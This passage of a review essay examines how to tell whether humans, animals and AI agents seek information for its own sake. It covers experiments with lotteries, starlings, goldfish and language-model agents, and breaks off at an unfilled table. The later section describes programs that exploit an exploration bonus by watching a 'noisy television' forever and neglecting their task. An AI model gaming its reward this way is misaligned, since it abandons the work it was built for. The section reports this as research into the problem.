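Comparing agents with different discount factors works much like changing the horizon. The two carpenters behaved identically at a discount factor of 0.9, although one got a reward of 4.5 for reaching the workshop and the other 5 for selling the table. At a discount factor of 0.5, a sale tomorrow is worth only 2.5 today, so the carpenter who wants the sale accepts 3 for the timber at home, while the one who likes reaching the workshop still goes there.

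Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer can recover a reward function up to a constant from two agents with that reward function and the same environment but different discount factors, if the available actions differ enough in their effects. Observing more agents can't make this possible if some part of the world, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else. An agent might love sunny days, but its behavior won't show this if it can't affect how many there are.

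Raising the stakes works like lengthening the horizon. If the prize for naming the ball's color doubles, the first peek is worth 0.50 in better guesses instead of 0.25, but it still provides 0.19 bits. The observer can again extend the line back, this time to a prize of zero. This assumes that curiosity doesn't depend on the size of the prize, but in people it may. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants could accept pain to learn the result of a predetermined coin flip. They were more willing to do so when the expected reward was higher and when the two possible rewards were further apart, even though the information was always useless. So if someone gives up more for information when the stakes rise, that is weak evidence of an instrumental motive.

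### A trusted delegate and an erased memory

A choice can separate the two motives if someone else acts on the information. Suppose a doctor will read a patient's scan and choose the treatment, and the patient can pay to see the report. If the patient trusts the doctor completely and has no other use for the report, seeing it won't improve their health, however important the scan is to the treatment. A patient who wants to know for the sake of knowing would still pay. The doctor should choose the treatment whether or not the patient buys the report, because otherwise the patient might pay out of a desire to make their own decisions.

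A patient who doesn't fully trust the doctor may have a practical reason to read the report. If the right treatment is worth 1,000 to the patient, and the patient sees a 1 percent chance of catching a mistake that would otherwise ruin it, reading the report is worth 10. Only a willingness to pay more than 10 would then be evidence of terminal curiosity. The patient may also want the diagnosis for decisions the doctor won't make, such as whether to change jobs.

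In the erasure test, an agent can pay to read an answer that it will forget before it can act on it. A purely instrumental agent has nothing to gain from reading it. A curious agent's choice depends on whether it values finding out or knowing. Suppose its reward at each step is the fall in its entropy, measured in bits. Reading how a fair coin landed then earns it 1 and forgetting loses it 1, so it will pay nothing if it doesn't discount later rewards. If it is rewarded for finding out but not penalized for forgetting, it will pay up to 1. A purchase is therefore evidence against a purely instrumental motive, but a refusal fits either an instrumental agent or one that values lasting knowledge.

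No one can reliably erase one fact from a person's memory. With a computer program, an experimenter can restore a copy saved before the program read the answer, but must also undo anything the program wrote or changed after the save, because those changes could pass information to the restored copy.

### Signals that never change the best action

If only finitely many actions are ever worth taking, there are ranges of belief within which further information has no instrumental value, because it wouldn't change which action is best. An agent that values bits of information for their own sake would still value more information within those ranges. The last row of the table relies on this difference.

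Suppose a farmer can plant one of three crops, with payoffs taken from an example in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019). The first earns 3 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. The second earns 2 either way. The third earns 2.5 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. If p is the probability of a wet year, the crops earn on average 3(1 − p), 2 and 2.5p respectively. The first is best when p is below 1/3, the second when p is between 1/3 and 4/5, and the third when p is above 4/5.

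A farmer who starts at 50 percent will plant the second crop. A weak forecast that moves this belief to either 35 or 65 percent is worth nothing, since the second crop is still best in both cases. A stronger forecast that moves it to 20 or 80 percent is worth 0.2, because half the time the farmer will switch to the first crop and earn 2.4 on average instead of 2.

The argument works for any finite set of useful actions. The curve of best attainable payoffs then has a finite number of straight pieces, and a signal that moves beliefs only along one piece is worth nothing. The same reasoning applies with more than two states, where the ranges of belief become regions. De Lara and Gossner also prove the converse, that a signal is worth nothing only if some action that was best at the start is still best after every possible result.

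Entropy is strictly concave, so any signal that might change the agent's beliefs lowers it on average. An agent that values information for its own sake therefore places some value on every such signal. The weak forecast provides about 0.066 bits. At a price of 0.01, an instrumental farmer would refuse it, but a farmer who valued each bit at more than about 0.15 would buy it.

To use this test, the observer must know where the ranges are. Whitmeyer showed how to locate them from an agent's rankings of signals, but the method assumes that the agent values signals only for their use in a decision. Giving the agent a simple decision with known payoffs is safer. If the agent chooses from a continuum of actions, as the forecaster with the logarithmic score does, there may be no ranges.

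The test also fails if the agent expects more evidence before it has to decide, as when a third peek through the clouded window made the second one useful. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023) asked people to guess whether a jar was red or blue. Sixty of the jar's 100 balls matched its color. Participants saw some randomly drawn balls for free and could pay to see more. They earned 1,000 for a right guess and 300 for a wrong one.

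Suppose a participant has seen three red balls and one blue. The chance that the jar is red is 9/13, and one more ball can't change the best guess, so buying it is worth nothing. Another participant has seen two red balls and knows that two more free ones are coming. The chance that the jar is red is again 9/13. But if this participant buys a ball now, it and the two free ones might all be blue, which would make blue the better guess. The purchased ball raises the chance of a right guess by about 2.2 percentage points, so it is worth about 15.5. Aycinena and colleagues found that people in situations like the second bought more balls, as the theory predicts. An agent with a long future may always expect more evidence of some kind, as the second participant does.

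### Habits, mistakes and other motives

Even when a signal is useless, an agent may buy it for reasons unrelated to curiosity. It may look things up out of habit because information has usually helped it before, or it may have misunderstood the offer. It may also want something else from the information, such as relief from worry or the pleasure of looking forward to a prize.

Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, designed a set of treatments to distinguish several motives for seeking information. In one treatment, a computer drew a ball from one of two equally likely urns and put $20 in box A or box B, depending on the letter on the ball. The first urn contained only A balls and the second contained 60 A balls and 40 B balls, so box A was the better choice whichever urn the computer had used. Before choosing a box, participants could pay $0.50 to learn which urn it was,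 and 18 of 23 did.

The implied price per bit depends on what participants wanted to know. Learning which urn the computer used gives one bit of information about the urn, but only about 0.24 bits about where the money is. The price of $0.50 therefore implies that participants would pay at least $0.50 per bit if they were curious about the urn, and at least about $2.10 per bit if they were curious about where the money was.

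Some of them may not have realized that they would choose box A either way. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992) suggests that people often don't think through what they would do after each possible outcome. Eliaz and Schotter describe an experiment in which students could get a large discount on a holiday if they paid before an important exam. Most gave up the discount to wait for their results, but after the results came out, most said they would have gone whether they had passed or failed.

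To check for this mistake, Eliaz and Schotter had another group say which box they would choose for each urn before deciding whether to pay. In this group 11 of 21 still paid, and all 11 had said they would choose box A for both urns. The lower figure suggests confusion explains some of the first group's purchases, but apparently not all.

A third group could pay to learn which urn it was only after choosing a box, and one of 21 did. A person curious about the urn should have been about as curious after choosing as before. Eliaz and Schotter conclude that most buyers wanted to feel confident while making the decision. This motive isn't instrumental in the ordinary sense, since the feeling didn't help anyone win, but it isn't a general desire for knowledge either. Someone who had run only the first treatment could have mistaken this motive for curiosity.

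Separating curiosity from pleasant anticipation requires a different design. Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019), in *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, showed people two lotteries, told them they would receive a prize from each, and let them see one of the prizes early. People who want to reduce their uncertainty about the total as much as possible should look at the lottery with the wider spread of prizes, even if its average prize is lower. People who want to enjoy looking forward to a large prize should look at the one with the higher average. Of 257 participants, 127 responded to both spread and average, while only 43 responded to spread alone. For many of these people, the amount they paid for early news would reflect both curiosity and anticipation.

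People might also have chosen the lottery with the higher average because they thought they would be paid according to the lottery they looked at. Kobayashi and Ravaioli had participants confirm that they understood the rules, and gave some of them a second task in which their choice did affect their earnings. These participants chose differently in the two tasks, which suggests they knew that their choice affected their earnings only in the second.

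A control group helps separate choices made for information from those due to unrelated habits or errors. In the experiments by Embrey and colleagues, people sometimes chose the lower-paying option even when it gave them no early news, so only the additional choices of that option in the group with early news could be due to the information. Repeating the choice also helps, because a habit of buying information may weaken as the agent learns that the information is never useful. But curiosity might fade with repetition too, so a decline in purchases doesn't show that they were due to habit.

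### Choosing the agent's environment

An observer who can design many situations can learn far more about an agent than one who watches it in a single situation. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) work out how much more. They distinguish two reasons why behavior may not reveal an agent's reward function. Some reward functions differ only in their units or by a constant, and lead to the same behavior in every environment. Others lead to the same behavior in the environments the observer has tried, but would lead to different behavior in some other environment.

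They illustrate the second case with a maze. An agent always takes the shortest path to square x, which passes through square y. The agent may want only x, or it may want y as well. The observer can move the walls so that y is no longer on the way and see whether the agent still goes there. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, the observer also learns something about how much it values each. Similarly, if a scientist gathers data on the way to a patent, the observer would like to know whether she would still gather the data if it couldn't lead to one.

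An observer who can create any environment can find the reward of every state with a simple method. The observer first has the agent choose between pairs of states, keeping the preferred state from each pair until only the best is left, then finds the worst state in the same way. For each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. A single environment can include such a choice for every state at once, so the number of environments needed grows very slowly with the number of states. With 100 states, about 20 environments are enough to find every reward to within 1 percent of the difference between the best and worst rewards.

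This is consistent with the earlier results about hidden motives because the method depends on strong assumptions. There must be finitely many possible states, and the observer must know them all. Rewards must depend only on which state the agent is in. The agent must understand each new environment and behave optimally in it. Even then, a reward of zero in every state would fit anything the agent did.

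The assumptions are harder to meet when the states are belief states. The observer would need to know what the agent believes and be able to move the agent from any belief state to any other, which would sometimes mean making it forget. Some of these moves are impossible in principle for an agent that updates correctly. For example, no honest signal is certain to raise such an agent's confidence from 50 to 90 percent.

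Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can choose only from a limited set of environments. Their method picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions still consistent with the agent's behavior. They tested it on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the observer could add or remove walls but not change how the agent moved. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best standard method they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5, so the observer needed several mazes to do well.

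### When knowing counts as an outcome

All of these tests require distinguishing what an agent gets from what it knows. Economists sometimes remove this distinction by treating a person's beliefs as part of the payoff. In Eliaz and Schotter's model, a person's payoff is the chance of winning plus an extra amount for feeling confident. In one version, the extra amount is the square of the chance. A person who doesn't know which urn the computer used has an 80 percent chance of winning with box A, and a payoff of 0.8 + 0.8² = 1.44. Learning the urn changes the chance to either 100 or 60 percent, and raises the average payoff to 0.8 + ½(1²) + ½(0.6²) = 1.48. If winning the $20 counts as 1, the information is worth 0.04, or $0.80, so this person would pay the $0.50 fee.

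We could do the same for curiosity by subtracting λ times the agent's entropy from its ordinary payoff. Being well informed would then be one of the agent's goals, and looking inside a box would be a means to it. Any signal that might change the agent's beliefs would affect a payoff it can still influence, so the first condition of the proof would never hold. The agent could keep buying signals that are useless for its ordinary payoff and still count as purely instrumental.

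No experiment can refute this description, because it would fit any purchase of information. The question about motives has an answer only if the observer decides before the test which outcomes count as uses. Money, food and health are natural candidates because we can describe them without mentioning what the agent knows. Relief from worry is less clear, but the observer can test for it separately. If a pill would bring the same relief, a person who wanted only relief would be just as willing to buy the pill as the answer.

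If a curious person's pleasure comes from knowing the answer and not from anything they can do with it, calling the motive instrumental doesn't change how they will behave. The most they will pay for a signal is still V + λG. Calling the motive instrumental because information is a means to the pleasure of knowing would also imply that nobody likes music for its own sake, only the pleasure of hearing it.

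## Experiments in which people and animals pay for information they cannot use

People and some animals give up rewards for information they can't use, which a purely instrumental agent would not do. Volunteers in one experiment gave up about 3 percent of their winnings to learn lottery results a few seconds early, and starlings in another gave up most of the food they could have had. Researchers have proposed practical reasons for these preferences. Some, if correct, would mean that the person or animal doesn't want knowledge for its own sake, while others only explain how such a want could have evolved.

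### Learning a lottery result early

In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) tested 80 staff and students at the University of Melbourne, 40 in each of two experiments. On every trial, participants had a 50 percent chance of winning 20 cents. They knew the computer had already determined the result. While they waited to learn it, they watched five cards turn over one at a time from whichever of two sets they had chosen. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss. In the other set, the colors were unrelated to the result.

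The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, depending on the trial. Participants paid only if they won, so at the top price they paid 2.5 cents on average. The result of the lottery carries one bit of information, so anyone who deliberately bought at that price valued the bit at 2.5 cents or more, assuming they had no other motive.

In the first experiment, participants chose the informative set on 43.95 percent of trials and gave up 2.87 percent of their available winnings, or roughly 30 cents in an hour. They bought less often as the price rose, which suggests that even small prices mattered to them, but some still bought at 5 cents. Even if they took every free offer, they must have bought about a quarter of the time when the news had a price. Their interest didn't fade over seven blocks of trials, though it might have if they had been buying news only to learn how the game worked.

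Participants might also have chosen the informative cards because they were less boring to watch. To keep people watching both sets, Bennett and colleagues occasionally replaced a card with a white X, and participants lost a dollar if they didn't press a key within 1.5 seconds. They responded in time to nearly all of these cards, about equally often in the two sets. They may still have found the informative cards somewhat more engaging.

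Bennett and colleagues compared two models of these choices. In one, a person cares only about expected money. In the other, uncertainty also makes the prospect of money less attractive. At each step, this model multiplies the value of what lies ahead by

$$e^{-kH}$$

where H is the entropy of the result, given the cards so far, and k measures how much the person dislikes uncertainty. With the uninformative set, H stays at one bit until the end. With the informative set, it averages about 0.90 bits after one card, 0.61 after three and 0.38 after four, and the fifth card always brings it to zero. The model with the penalty gave the better account of 37 of the 40 participants, even after an allowance for its extra parameter. It also did better overall when the researchers left out the free offers.

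Participants learned the result 18 seconds after the wait began whichever set they chose, so they were paying only to get one bit sooner. Someone who valued each bit equally whenever it arrived would have had no reason to pay. A taste for knowledge can therefore explain the purchases only if it makes early information worth more than late information, as a continuing penalty on remaining uncertainty does.

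This also affects whether we should call the motive a dislike of uncertainty or a liking for information. Bennett and colleagues point out that they could rewrite their penalty for uncertainty as a bonus for information, and that behavior alone may not distinguish the two. But the bonus would have to be larger for earlier information, because both sets of cards reveal the same amount by the end.

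In the second experiment, a card turned over every 1, 3 or 5 seconds, so the wait lasted 6, 18 or 30 seconds. Participants chose the news about as often as before, on 42.89 percent of trials, and gave up 2.75 percent of their winnings. They wanted it slightly more when the cards turned faster. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people pay to avoid time spent in doubt, since the news saves more of that time when the cards turn slowly. The model with the penalty predicts no difference, because it measures the wait in cards rather than seconds. Bennett and colleagues suggest that people discount information that arrives later, but the discounting would have to be steep. If people valued each bit and discounted at a constant rate, information would have to lose roughly a tenth of its value every second for them to prefer the news in the fastest condition over the slowest. The effect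 was small, and Bennett and colleagues say it needs further study.

### Confidence before a decision

Eliaz and Schotter attribute such purchases to a wish to feel confident while deciding. Their participants rarely paid to learn which urn the computer had used once they had chosen a box. To test this explanation further, they added a third urn. In one version, the computer was equally likely to use an urn in which every ball favored box A, one in which about 76 percent did, or one in which 51 percent did, so box A was always the better choice. Before choosing a box, participants could pay $0.50 to ask whether the computer had used one particular urn of the three.

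Of 32 people, 18 paid. Thirteen of them asked about the worst urn, three about the best and two about the middle one. Someone curious about which urn it was would have had no reason to prefer any of these questions, since each provides about 0.92 bits of information about that. Someone curious about where the money was should have asked about the best urn, because that question provides about 0.17 bits about the money's location, compared with about 0.11 for the question about the worst urn. So wanting as much information as possible doesn't explain why most buyers asked about the worst urn. Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people wanted to rule out the worst case before committing themselves.

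Bennett and colleagues reply that confidence in a decision can't explain their results, because their participants had no decision to feel confident about. Differences in price and waiting time may reconcile the two experiments. Eliaz and Schotter's lowest fee was $0.50, 20 times the highest average price in the card game. Someone who valued one bit of information at 5 cents would have bought news about the cards and refused to pay for news about the urn. Eliaz and Schotter's participants who had already chosen a box also received their payment almost at once, so the news would have spared them very little waiting. In a small follow-up study, Eliaz and Schotter found weak evidence that more people paid when there was a delay between the decision and the result.

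Many people therefore probably have a slight preference for early news and a stronger wish for reassurance when they have to choose.

### Good news and questions on people's minds

People's choices also depend on how good or bad they expect the news to be. The experiment that let people see one of two lottery prizes early also had a version with losses, in which 140 people started with a stock of points and lost some in each of two lotteries. They tended to look at the lottery with the smaller average loss. The size of the average loss did not affect how much uncertainty they could remove, so this preference suggests that they wanted to avoid dwelling on the larger loss.

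*The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) divides the demand for information into its instrumental value, curiosity, and the wish to direct attention toward pleasant beliefs and away from unpleasant ones. In its theory, curiosity about a question equals the expected fall in entropy multiplied by the attention the person is already giving the question. So the value of a bit, λ, varies between questions and can change within a day. Golman and colleagues tested the theory in five online experiments with 2,361 people, who could exert effort to get information.

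In two of the experiments, people could win a $2 bonus by solving three picture puzzles in a row. The last puzzle was hard, and most failed it. They could then click a button to see the answer, but this took repeated clicks, and they didn't know how many. For some people, the first two puzzles had been easy, so they had usually missed the bonus only because of the last one. They clicked 5.68 times on average. Others had usually failed one of the earlier puzzles as well, and they clicked 4.34 times on average. Neither group could still win the bonus, and the answer was no more useful to the first group than to the second.

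Delay had a similar effect. When people could ask for the answer immediately, 64 percent clicked the five times needed to see it, compared with 38 percent when they had to wait until the next day. The answer contained the same information the next day, but the question was probably less on their minds by then.

In the other three experiments, people judged which emotion each of 40 photographed faces showed. To find out their exact score, they had to do a dull, unpaid task for about three minutes. Of those who stood to win $1 for a good score, 42.3 percent completed the task, compared with 30.9 percent of those who stood to win 5 cents. Everyone would learn whether they had won the bonus even if they skipped the task, and knowing their exact score couldn't change whether they had won.

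In another of these experiments, people received an email offering them the chance to learn their test score. Within an hour, 29.7 percent of those who had just taken the test started the task, compared with 19.1 percent of those who had taken it a day earlier. Over the whole week, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The last experiment varied whether people expected good news. Golman and colleagues told each person that their score was one of two values, so learning which one gave them at most one bit of information. They also showed how the two values compared with other people's scores. When both values were above average, 60.4 percent of people did the task to find out which was theirs. This fell to 54.0 percent when one was good and the other bad, and to 38.7 percent when both were below average.

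A score on a test of reading faces might be useful in daily life, so these experiments meet the condition of irrelevance less well than the card game does. But usefulness doesn't easily explain the pattern. People who did badly had at least as much practical reason to look at their scores as people who did well, yet they looked less often. A larger bonus doesn't make the exact score more useful either. Among people who expected only good news, some of the demand probably came from the pleasure of confirming it. The puzzle experiments are better evidence of curiosity, since the answer to a puzzle would not please or hurt many people much.

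### Early news as a help in planning

Pierson and Goodman (2014), in *Uncertainty and Denial*, propose that news can have a practical use even when it can't change an outcome, because it tells people whether to start planning for that outcome. They asked 300 people to imagine being locked in a room for an hour, with some chance of gaining or losing a sum of money at the end. The sums ranged from $10 to $10,000. Participants said how strongly they would want to learn the result at the start of the hour.

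On average, people wanted to know, and their interest was greater when more money was at stake and for losses than for gains. When the information was free, interest also rose with the probability of the event, even above 50 percent, where uncertainty begins to fall. If people cared only about how much uncertainty the information removed, their interest would have peaked at 50 percent. Pierson and Goodman explain the result by saying that a likely event is more worth planning for. When people had to pay to know, interest was highest at intermediate probabilities, though the effect was small. Pierson and Goodman suggest that people who are almost sure of an event can plan for it without buying confirmation.

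*The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* (Bari and Gershman, 2025) uses a simpler version of this model. A person can buy the news and plan only if the event is going to happen, plan without knowing, or not think about the event. In one example, a successful plan is worth 1.5, planning costs 0.8, the news costs 0.1, and not thinking about the event is worth 0.25. If the event has a 70 percent chance of happening, buying the news is worth 0.7(1.5 − 0.8) − 0.1 = 0.39. Planning without it is worth 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.25, the same as not thinking about the event, so the person gains 0.14 by buying. At 90 percent, buying is worth 0.53 and planning without the news is worth 0.55, so the person should plan without buying it.

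Bari and Gershman put hypothetical choices of this kind to 227 people, with $1,000 to win or lose. People with more physical symptoms of anxiety were more willing to pay for the news, and those with more negative moods were less willing. In the fitted model, both differences came from how much people would gain by using information to plan. Bari and Gershman describe people as behaving *as if* they used the news to plan. But nobody in the study had a real event to plan for, so the results can't show that planning was the reason for their answers. Unlike Pierson and Goodman's participants, these people wanted the news more when they might win than when they might lose, which could also reflect the pleasure of looking forward to a prize.

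The planning explanation fits some cases better than others. Someone who may lose $10,000 in an hour could, if told now, use that hour to work out how to pay the rent. The news is useful to them, so wanting it is no evidence of terminal curiosity. But in the card game, people learned whether they had won 20 cents only a few seconds sooner than they otherwise would have, and it is hard to think of a plan that those seconds would improve.

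Pierson and Goodman could reply that the explanation still applies, because they don't claim that people consciously want to plan. They suggest that planning is the goal that shaped how people seek information, and that a person may simply feel nervous and look for news to feel better. If so, planning explains why people feel nervous but isn't what they want in the card game. They may want to know or just to relieve the nervousness, and we can't tell which from the planning explanation.

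An experimenter could test whether planning is a present motive by giving people an absorbing task for the whole hour, so that they could not plan. If they wanted the news only to plan, they should stop paying for it. Even if they kept paying, planning could explain how they came to want the news.

### Starlings that give up food for news

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave starlings a similar choice, but the birds had to give up much more food to get the information. They pecked one of two keys. One led to food 20 percent of the time, and its color changed at once to show whether food was coming. The other led to food 50 percent of the time, but its colors didn't show whether food was coming. The birds had to wait ten seconds with either key, so they couldn't use the information.

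In an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, six starlings chose the informative key 99.9 percent of the time, giving up 60 percent of the food they could have had. The researchers then reduced how often that key led to food. When it did so only 10 percent of the time, the birds still almost always chose it, losing 80 percent of the available food. At 5 percent, they chose it about 75 percent of the time on average, but the birds varied so much that this could have been chance. When it never led to food, they switched to the other key.

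The top price in the card game was a quarter of a person's expected winnings, and people refused it more than half the time. The starlings accepted a much larger loss almost every time. At 10 percent, they gave up an average of 0.4 of a food reward each time they chose the informative key. If they did this only because they disliked uncertainty, then escaping ten seconds of one-bit uncertainty must have been worth at least 0.4 of a reward to them.

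The birds did understand the colors. When they could choose between the colors directly, they preferred the one that meant certain food to those that meant a 50 percent chance, and they rarely chose the one that meant no food. But a bird could know what every color meant and still misjudge how much food each key provided over a day, and therefore how much food it lost by preferring one key.

In a second experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed one group of birds the informative colors only after the ten-second wait. These birds almost always chose the key with more food. For another group, they removed the color that meant food was coming but kept the one that meant it wasn't. Those birds at first preferred the key with more food, but as they learned how the keys worked over a few sessions, they gave up that food and chose the informative key about 98 percent of the time.

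Monkeys, rats and pigeons have also preferred early news in experiments of this kind. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports striking similarities in how humans and monkeys combine the value of such information with the value of the rewards.

### The goldfish experiment

A simpler explanation, which psychologists call *conditioned reinforcement*, is that animals come to like signals they associate with food. If the good signal attracts them more than the bad one puts them off, they will keep choosing the informative option to see the good signal. If so, the animal wants good news and has no interest in reducing its uncertainty. The choices of the starlings that never saw a color for good news are some evidence against this explanation, although those birds might have come to like the blank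 key that preceded food.

Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, tested this explanation in goldfish, which are distantly related to birds and mammals. Goldfish also learn by association, so they should have the preference too if conditioned reinforcement is enough to produce it. Eight goldfish chose between two sides of a tank, each of which led to a food pellet half the time, after a five-second wait. On one side, a colored circle showed immediately whether food was coming, while on the other the circles did not indicate this.

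Over 30 days and more than 500 choices each, the fish as a group developed no preference for either side. When only one side was available, they took slightly longer to swim to the informative one. They had learned what the circles meant, since they stayed near the feeder when food was certain or possible and swam away when no food was coming.

The fish gave up nothing by choosing the informative side, so even a weak taste for information should have led them to prefer it. In this respect, their indifference is better evidence against such a taste than a refusal to give something up for information would have been. But the experiment used only eight fish, and their wait was half as long as the starlings'. Longer waits have strengthened the preference for information in other species.

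Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that conditioned reinforcement isn't sufficient to produce the preference in goldfish, and that some birds and mammals may have evolved a separate mechanism for seeking information. But when the fish could choose directly between circles, they chose the one that meant certain food over those that meant a 50 percent chance only 46 percent of the time, so the good signal had no extra attraction for them. They also avoided the circle that meant no food. Conditioned reinforcement would not be expected to make such an animal prefer the informative side, so the result is weak evidence about whether conditioned reinforcement explains the preference in starlings. Ajuwon and colleagues recognize both findings, and suggest removing the bad signal to see whether the fish then come to prefer the informative side.

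### Whether the preference would pay in nature

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the starlings' preference suits the wild, where a predator that learns its prey will escape can give up the chase. Suppose a chase lasts t seconds and succeeds with probability p, and the predator needs s seconds to find each prey. If we ignore the time it takes to eat, the average catch per second is

$$\frac{p}{s+t}\quad\text{without news,}\qquad \frac{p}{s+pt}\quad\text{with news at the start of the chase}$$

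because a predator with news spends time only on the chases that will succeed. If the animal also leaves search time out of its calculation, these become p/t and 1/t. The informative prey then looks better however rarely the predator can catch it, which matches how the starlings chose.

Search time can reduce how much a starling eats even if the bird ignores it. The experiment had 25 seconds between trials. If the birds had been free to quit as soon as they saw bad news, the informative key would have provided food once every 135 seconds on average, and the other key once every 70 seconds. With these chances of food and a ten-second chase, preferring the informative key would yield more food only if finding the next prey took less than about 3.3 seconds. The argument explains well why early news might be valuable in nature, but not why birds should accept such large losses of food for it.

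It also combines two claims with different implications for motive. The first is that natural selection favored a preference for early news because wild animals can use it. Even if so, a starling may still want the news for its own sake. The second is that starlings don't count the time they spend waiting after bad news. If that is right, they may want only food and misjudge how quickly each key provides it, in which case curiosity doesn't explain their choices.

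The goldfish result partly fits the claim about natural selection. Ajuwon and colleagues note that goldfish belong to a family that feeds mostly by suction and scavenging, so they may have few chases to abandon. But the researchers add that only research in the wild could show whether this explains the difference, and laboratory breeding may also have changed the fish.

Two other explanations concern only the origin of the preference, and both are compatible with terminal curiosity. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues find that a taste for predicting rewards is useful in their models of natural environments, and that combining the values implied by several theories of this taste works better than relying on one. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the usefulness of information is often too hard to calculate, and that a general taste for information may lead people to explore in those cases. They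 add that no single strength of this taste would be best everywhere.

The possibility that starlings misjudge their food supply is a more direct challenge, and an experiment could test it. Every trial would end in food, and the early signal would show only which of two equally liked foods was coming. Neither signal would predict a better outcome than the other, and the birds would have no unrewarded waits to leave out when estimating their food supply. If starlings still gave up food for the signal, a failure to count waiting time could not be the reason.

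## Tests on trained artificial agents

Researchers have to guess what a starling wants, but they can write a program's reward function themselves, so they can use programs to check whether a behavioral test gives the right answer. If they add a reward for surprise, they know that the program seeks surprise for its own sake, whatever else it seeks. Language models are harder to judge because nobody can determine their motives, if they have any, just from their training.

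### Agents with a built-in motive

One way to make a program explore is to reward it for prediction errors. The program predicts what it will observe next, and the worse its prediction, the larger its reward. As it explores a place, its predictions improve and the reward there fades, so it moves on. But if it comes across a television that flips between random images, its predictions never improve, so the reward never fades and the program may watch forever. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*.

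Lidayan and colleagues reproduced the problem in a world with eight positions in a row. The program started at one end, and the only ordinary reward was at the other. At the second and third positions it could also "watch television", which moved it at random to one of those two positions. The program could predict any other move perfectly after seeing it once, but it predicted the television's result correctly only half the time, however long it watched. When the bonus for prediction errors was large enough, the program reliably learned to watch television and collected almost none of the ordinary reward.

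A common remedy is to reward *learning progress*, which *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) defines as the improvement in a model's prediction of an observation after learning from it. Random images bring no such reward, since the program can't learn to predict them. Programs that instead get a bonus for unfamiliar images would stop watching a television with only a few images, but could watch one with endless new images forever. An observer could therefore learn something about a program's bonus from the kind of television it keeps watching.

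In another experiment, Lidayan and colleagues gave programs 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 every time. The first program had no bonus and explored only by sometimes pulling a lever at random. A second program got a shaped bonus based on how many different levers it had tried. It tried more levers than the first, then settled on the rewarding one, as we would expect from the shaping theorem. A third got an *entropy bonus* equal to 10 times the entropy (a measure of variety) of its last ten pulls. It kept leaving the rewarding lever to pull others.

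The size of the bonus explains why. If the program leaves the lever that gives ordinary reward once every ten steps to pull another, it loses an average of 1 per step in ordinary reward, but its bonus rises by more than 3 per step. It therefore gains by switching even when it has nothing left to learn about the other levers.

These cases can calibrate a behavioral test because the programs' goals are already known. An observer who saw the third program leave the paying lever might call it curious about the other levers, but it seeks only variety in its own actions. It would give up nothing to learn a fact that didn't help it vary them. The opposite problem arises with the second program, whose designers rewarded it for exploring. Once it has settled, its choices among the levers look just like those of a program that got no such reward.

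A program trained only on the rewards from its task can also look curious if it hasn't finished training. Lidayan and colleagues trained programs to play a game of ten pulls on two levers, one of which gave a reward 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Programs trained without any bonus at first explored more than was worthwhile and gradually learned to explore less. It would have been wrong to classify the early versions as curious, because their extra exploration came from incomplete training rather than from valuing information for its own sake.

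A program that values only information gain would be the most useful calibration case, but it is hard to build. Elmoznino and colleagues studied rewards based on the predictions of an *in-context learner*, a model that improves its predictions from recent observations without changing its internal settings. They proved that no reward calculated from finitely many of these predictions equals the expected information gain in every environment. Such a reward can come close over long sequences when the result of an action doesn't depend on the agent's current situation. Lever problems meet this condition, so they are a good place to start, but a test that works on simple programs with levers might still fail on a language model.

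### A language model and a useless key

GPT-OSS-20B is a small language model from OpenAI. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked it to find its way to a goal square in a grid. In some grids a locked door blocked the path, and the model had to pick up a key first, which it did every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless.

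The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. About 97 percent of its moves were the best available, and 75 percent of the rest went toward the key. Some of those would have gone that way by chance, so not all of them show an attraction to the key. In another set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67 percent of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in identical grids without a key.

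The model could see the whole grid, including the key, and picking up the key revealed nothing, so this behavior isn't curiosity. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and didn't always suppress the association when the task made it irrelevant. If so, a habit that was useful in one setting continued in another where it wasn't. An observer who knew only about the second setting might conclude that the model valued keys for their own sake.

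Similarly, a model that has learned from many examples that opening files for information tends to help might open a file that can't help. The experiment with the key meets the first of the three conditions for testing motives, since the key was irrelevant to the task. The other two may not have been met, because the model may not have realized that the key was useless, and a short detour rarely stopped it from reaching the goal.

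### Ignoring an answer in plain sight

Language models can also show surprisingly little interest in information. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents, which issue commands to a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. In two sets of tasks, the researchers put the complete answer in a file called "solution" in the agent's working folder. In a third, they added a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". The table gives the ranges, for three models, of how often agents saw the file or command and how often they opened or used it.

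| Tasks | Saw the answer was there | Opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
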